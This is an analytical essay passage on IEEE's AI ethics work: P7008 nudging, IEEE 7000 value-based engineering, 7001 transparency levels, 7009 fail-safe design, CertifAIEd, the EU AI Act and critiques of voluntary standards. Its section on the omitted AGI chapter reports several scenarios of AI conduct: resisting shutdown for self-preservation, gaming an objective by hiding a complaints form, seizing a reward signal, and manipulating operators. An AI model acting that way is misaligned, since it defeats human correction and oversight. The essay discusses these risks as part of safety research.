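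If clicking "accept" isn't real consent to the use of data, then even for healthy adults, clicking "allow encouraging messages" isn't clearly real consent to emotional influence. The volunteers' demand that users be able to recognise each nudge as it happens is therefore more useful than the opt-in.

IEEE's standards project on nudging is P7008, the *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. Its project page defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to change how a user acts or feels. Behavioural economists usually mean something narrower, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, which leaves people free to buy cake. P7008's definition also covers hidden manipulation, so calling something a nudge in this sense doesn't imply that it is acceptable.

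The word "designed" could exclude behaviour that no engineer planned. For example, an AI companion might learn that users stay longer when it says it will miss them. The newer description in IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* handles this case better because it covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". *Wanted*, a call for volunteers from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, describes systems that choose whom to nudge, tailor the method to each person and learn from the results. It bases the project on respect for "informed, non-coerced choice".

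The draft would require organisations to produce documents as evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. Auditors could inspect these documents, but a company can document its precautions carefully and still leave its users worse off.

P7008 remains unfinished more than nine years after IEEE authorised it in June 2017. IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) extended the authorisation only until 31 December 2026, and IEEE (2026) does not list P7008 among its approvals for June, July and September. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC may finish first. Their own draft on "AI-enhanced nudging" was open for public comment from July to September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

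### Version 1 on advanced AI

The volunteers' most technical demands are in a chapter of Version 1 that the First Edition leaves out. The committee on AGI and superintelligence, led by Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, wrote the chapter and drew heavily on AI safety research. The committee first argues that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

The objective developers give an AI system rarely captures everything they want. A company might tell an AI agent to reduce customer complaints. An agent that can only draft replies will do little damage if it misunderstands what the company wants, but one that can edit the website could hide the complaints form. The committee also lists the risks that a system might take control of its reward signal, fail in conditions unlike those of its training, or try something harmful while exploring.

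The committee also cites Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running and has plenty of resources. A sufficiently capable system may therefore resist being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

For this reason the committee asks for corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown. Building one is harder than adding an off switch, because if developers reward a system for staying on, it has a reason to stop them from using the switch, and if they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to get itself shut down. The committee treats the problem as a subject for research and offers no solution.

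Its second argument is that developers may find it hard to add safety later. It compares this to the programming language C, which stores text as a row of characters ending in a zero. A program that copies the text keeps going until it reaches the zero. If the program has set aside room for 20 characters and doesn't check the length, an attacker can send 200. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may let the attacker take control of the computer. C's designers could have made the length easy to check by storing it at the start, but they wanted to save memory and keep the code elegant. Decades later, attacks of this kind were still among the most common and damaging.

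The analogy isn't perfect, because C's design was hard to change once so much software depended on it, whereas an AI company can replace a model within months. But companies tend to reuse their training methods from one model to the next, and the committee's advice was about methods. It wanted teams to choose, at the start, a way of building AI that would make the finished system easy to align with its operators' interests.

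The committee wants systems to be "safe by design", meaning that if everything goes to plan, they are safe without restraints. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, but can't because its developers have limited its actions, is not safe by design. Developers should still use monitoring, isolated test environments and limits on what a system can do, but as a backup in case the design fails.

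The committee also wanted review boards of impartial experts to follow each project from the beginning. Teams would agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Researchers would be able to raise safety concerns outside their company without fear of retaliation. The committee did not say whether a board could stop a project, and without that power a company could ignore its board's warnings.

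### What happened to the AGI and weapons chapters

Version 2 kept the AGI chapter and its main recommendations. The committee broadened its point about adding safety later, warning that designing for safety may be much harder late in development than early on.

Both drafts also had a chapter on autonomous weapons, written by a committee that Peter Asaro led by the time of the First Edition. Its members asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons and for audit trails that would let investigators hold people accountable. They also wanted engineers to understand the possible consequences of their work, and professional codes of ethics to cover that work.

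IEEE left both chapters out of the First Edition "for timing reasons", and neither seems to have appeared since. IEEE SA returned to weapons in *Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use, and Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), but a different group of experts wrote it.

The First Edition still says, under human rights, that A/IS "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". It omits the drafts' AGI chapter, which explained why a capable system might resist that control and asked developers to build systems that wouldn't.

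## The IEEE standards, their influence on policy, and the critics

IEEE created the 7000 series to help organisations turn broad principles into specific requirements that developers can test. People disagree about what would break a principle such as "respect privacy", so developers can't test it until it is turned into a requirement such as deleting an app's location records within 24 hours. Schiff and colleagues counted 14 proposed standards in the series by 2020.

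The most general of them, IEEE 7000-2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns while a team designs a system. IEEE authorised the project in June 2016, almost six months before Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out, so the standard did not begin as an adaptation of the report (IEEE, 2021). Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, also contributed much more to it than Havens did. She co-initiated the project, was the main author of the early drafts and served as vice-chair.

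### Following privacy through IEEE 7000

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives the example of a phone app for a fashion shop with many older customers. A customer who wants help presses a big green button, and the app uses her location to summon staff. The app is helpful, but it also tracks people.

The team first explores the context by describing what the app will do, where the data will go and which other companies will handle them. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, advise teams to include at least their immediate partners, because users will blame the product if a cloud provider leaks their data. The team also lists everyone the app could affect, including people who never use it. In the shop, these might include sales assistants whose managers could use the records to time them.

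Next, the team and these stakeholders look for values, using questions from three moral theories:

- Utilitarianism: what would be good or bad if people used the system on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which principles at stake does the team think society must preserve?

Students in Vienna analysed the shop's system. One group read a list of common principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which saw no list but visited the shop and talked to older customers, concluded that helpfulness mattered most. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning against starting from lists, but the groups may have differed more because of the visit than because of the list.

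The customers' preference alone doesn't decide the ranking. The team uses law and philosophy to add aspects of privacy that nobody mentioned, and then managers and stakeholder representatives rank the values. They have to consider whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and existing ethical guidelines. European data protection law would probably move privacy back up the ranking.

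The team then writes an "ethical value requirement" for each aspect of privacy, asks what could stop the app from meeting it, and designs a control against each threat. It records the whole chain in a Value Register, so an auditor can trace a feature back to the value behind it. In the entry below, the value, quality and requirement follow Spiekermann and Winkler, while the rest is illustrative and doesn't come from IEEE.

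| Part of the register | Entry for the shop's app |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Customers can consent easily, using information they can open at once and understand without expertise |
| Threat | A customer taps "allow" to get a discount and doesn't realise that the app tracks her all day |
| Control | The app uses her location only after she presses the help button, and stops when an assistant arrives |
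| Test | In a trial, nine in ten older customers can say when the app is tracking them |

Some requirements call for management rather than software. The help button is useless if the shop doesn't hire enough staff to answer it. For a high-risk system, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. It then records the risk that remains.

The team still has to decide how much privacy is enough. If the shop lowered its threshold to five customers in ten, the app could pass even if half of them misunderstood it. *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), the Standards Council of Canada's description of the international edition, states that the standard "does not give specific guidance" on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

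Spiekermann and Winkler prefer to start from values rather than norms because powerful people can abuse norms. A team would first have to ask which positive value a norm serves, which would help in the case of the landlords who turn away an ethnic minority. But they also believe that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, much as geometric principles do, and many philosophers reject that view. A team that doubts it can still follow the steps, but will have less to say to a stakeholder who sincerely disagrees with the result.

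### Evidence from case studies

The best-documented trial involved a start-up in Vienna that planned to offer medical consultations by video and refer patients to highly rated specialists. The team named 20 kinds of stakeholder, including students who might want sick notes on exam days, older people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned good ratings. Innovation management students then identified 54 ways the service could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote.

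In a case study with UNICEF's Yoma platform, the chief technology officer said that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and that they would "definitely use it again". Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development.

These results are encouraging evidence that the method helps people think of problems, but they don't show that the finished products harmed fewer people. A long list of potential harms can include many that would never happen. The people reporting the results also helped write the standard, but they are frank about its drawbacks. The start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. A company may also have to give up suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection.

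### Different explanations for different people

IEEE 7001 treats transparency as something a system can have in degrees. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped write. It covers five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Abbreviated versions for robots look like this:

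| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is interactive | A log records sensor readings, commands and movements with the time |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log uses a standard format and includes high-level decisions |
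| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

Winfield and colleagues apply the scales to a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. For investigators, they ask for level 3 rather than level 4 because the cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The maker has to justify leaving out the higher levels, which makes the decision easier to challenge.

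A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A companion chatbot could comply by providing a user manual and nothing for the other groups. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it is misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for every group.

IEEE later ratified the draft, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The definitions are concrete enough for others to use. For the experiment in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, researchers used IEEE 7001-2021 to decide what a service robot should tell the people it dealt with.

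The scales also partly answer critics who think the First Edition asks for the impossible by requiring an "unambiguous rationale" for every decision. Makers of neural networks often can't give one, and IEEE 7001 lets them admit this and accept a lower level. Winfield and colleagues argue that exposing such gaps is valuable in itself.

But a chatbot can easily produce a fluent answer to "why did you do that?" that may have little to do with what caused its behaviour. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes, so a made-up reason shouldn't count. An assessor can confirm that the chatbot answers the question, but may have no way to check that the answer is true. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people trust a model too much. For learned systems, the demand for an unambiguous rationale is better read as a research goal than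 as a condition for release.

### Failing safely

IEEE 7009 addresses fail-safe systems, which limit the harm when something goes wrong. A hospital delivery robot might stop if its camera breaks, for example, but it shouldn't stop in front of a fire exit. Failures may come from worn parts, a harsh environment or a system's poor model of its surroundings, according to *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022).

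IEEE's project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), came from Havens's email address and named Danit Gal as chair of the working group. Under the request, the standard would include procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving a poor result. IEEE (2024) repeats much of the request in its summary of the published standard but leaves out the scale.

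Ken Wallace, the group's current chair, calls the result a "requirement-based framework". The group's list of relevant research has grown to 505 sources, about 72% of them systematic reviews. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace warns readers not to assume that a listed source influenced the standard, a caveat missing from most claims about *Ethically Aligned Design*'s own influence.

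IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design, doesn't replace the omitted chapter on AGI, because it mainly covers malfunctions, not capable systems that resist being stopped. An extension, P7009.1, comes closer, because it is meant to support interventions when a system shows "anomalous behavior". IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and in June 2026 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed it as forthcoming.

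### Certification

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, for people and products. Product certification has four phases. The company and IEEE's experts agree on what to examine, identify the ethical risks and relevant criteria, and compare the product with those criteria. If the product passes, IEEE awards it a mark.

The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, but not well-being. An assessment can use only some of the four, as IEEE explains in its account of the first real-world test, with Vienna's municipal services company. A buyer who sees the mark therefore needs to ask which criteria the assessors used. The City of Vienna also earned the mark later.

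A cheaper option lets a trained assessor review a product and put it on a register as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE charges the company $499 a year for each listing and says this review does not meet the requirements for certification. Upgrading to the full certificate costs $2,999. Small companies can afford these prices, but customers could easily confuse the two labels.

### What counts under the EU AI Act

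Under the EU's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, authorities presume that a company following a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop these standards. IEEE is not one of them. The Commission then reviews each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

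EN 18286, the first standard to support the EU AI Act, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for companies that provide AI. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. IEEE says CertifAIEd "aligns with" emerging requirements, including the Act, but this does not give a company the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

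IEEE's standards could still matter if European bodies borrow from them. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, examined eight IEEE documents for the Commission's research service while the AI Act was under negotiation. They praised IEEE 7000 for turning values into traceable product requirements, but found that it could not cover the Act's risk management rules alone, partly because it concentrates on early design and includes too little on what happens after release. They recommended IEEE's draft standard on algorithmic bias as a source. They also found parts of IEEE 7001 useful for human oversight and record-keeping, but thought its highest levels of transparency might be hard to achieve.

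### Did Ethically Aligned Design influence policy?

IEEE says that the UN, the OECD and IBM have used *Ethically Aligned Design*. They may well have, but that wouldn't show that the report changed any of their decisions.

The OECD's 2019 AI principles begin with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which sounds like Havens. But the OECD's recommendation acknowledges work in other international forums only in general terms and doesn't name IEEE. In 2011 the OECD had also launched its Better Life Index, which compares well-being between countries, so the OECD may have influenced IEEE's volunteers on this subject more than the reverse.

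The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) name the IEEE P7000 series as an example of useful standards. This clearly acknowledges the standards projects, but does not credit *Ethically Aligned Design* as the source of the group's principles. Two of the initiative's leaders, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi, were members of the group, so the initiative's ideas could easily reach it. The guidelines also influenced IEEE, whose later specification for an AI trust label grades systems on six principles that all closely match requirements in the guidelines.

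IBM's guide for designers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, covers value alignment, the subject of the committee that Rossi co-led. But Rossi was IBM's AI ethics leader, so IBM may have used ideas that its own employee had helped put into the report.

In 2019, the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation asked that people be able to explain the decisions of "autonomous intelligent systems". This unusual phrase is close to IEEE's A/IS, and is better evidence of influence than a shared principle such as transparency would be. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines called for transparency, so a body could have taken that principle from almost any of them.

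The 2023 analysis for the Commission is stronger evidence because its writers say which IEEE documents they read and what Europe could take from them. It shows that the standards were seriously considered, but not that they changed the law. *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* likewise argues only that the P7000 standards could help lawmakers.

### Do principles and voluntary standards change anything?

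Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that broad agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they mean. Two companies can both endorse fairness while one wants equal treatment for every applicant and the other wants equal results for every group. Mittelstadt wrote that the difficult work of translating principles into practice is "kicked down the road like the proverbial can". Mittelstadt also compared AI with medicine, where doctors have a shared aim of helping patients, long-established ways to put principles into practice, and licences they can lose. AI developers mostly lack all three.

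Spiekermann and Winkler quote that line and offer IEEE 7000 as the missing method for translating principles into practice. It answers the criticism about method well, because it requires a team to write down what it means by fairness or privacy. But it doesn't give developers a shared duty to the public, and developers don't lose a licence for ignoring it.

Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 sets of guidelines and concluded that they rarely affect what developers do. Hagendorff relied partly on a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers showed some participants the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and asked everyone what they would do in 11 work situations. Participants who saw the code did not answer significantly differently from those who didn't.

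The experiment suggests that a document like *Ethically Aligned Design* may not change behaviour by itself. It is weaker evidence against IEEE 7000, which calls for managers to provide time, money and a trained "Value Lead", and requires the team to meet the people its product will affect. A developer who reads a code for a few minutes gets none of that. However, a company can still appoint a Value Lead and ignore that person's advice.

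Some readers found the report too long, vague or Western. At nearly 300 pages, the First Edition is hard to use in a product meeting. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes IEEE's framework as focused more on research than on industry. The standards are more practical than the report because a company can pick the one it needs. The complaint about Western bias is harder to dismiss. Version 2 added Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, but the three theories that IEEE 7000 applies to every project come from Mill, Aristotle and Kant. The standard adds a question from another tradition only where the local culture calls for one.

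Schiff and colleagues note that a company can demonstrate good faith and reduce its liability by following a voluntary standard. These incentives could encourage careful work, but a company could also use its compliance paperwork to defend a harmful product. Courts and regulators can reduce that risk by examining what happened to users as well as which steps the company followed.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a study comparing finished products made with and without IEEE 7000. Researchers could ask similar teams to design the same product, assign the standard to half of them at random, and have outsiders who don't know which teams used it check the products for harm to users.
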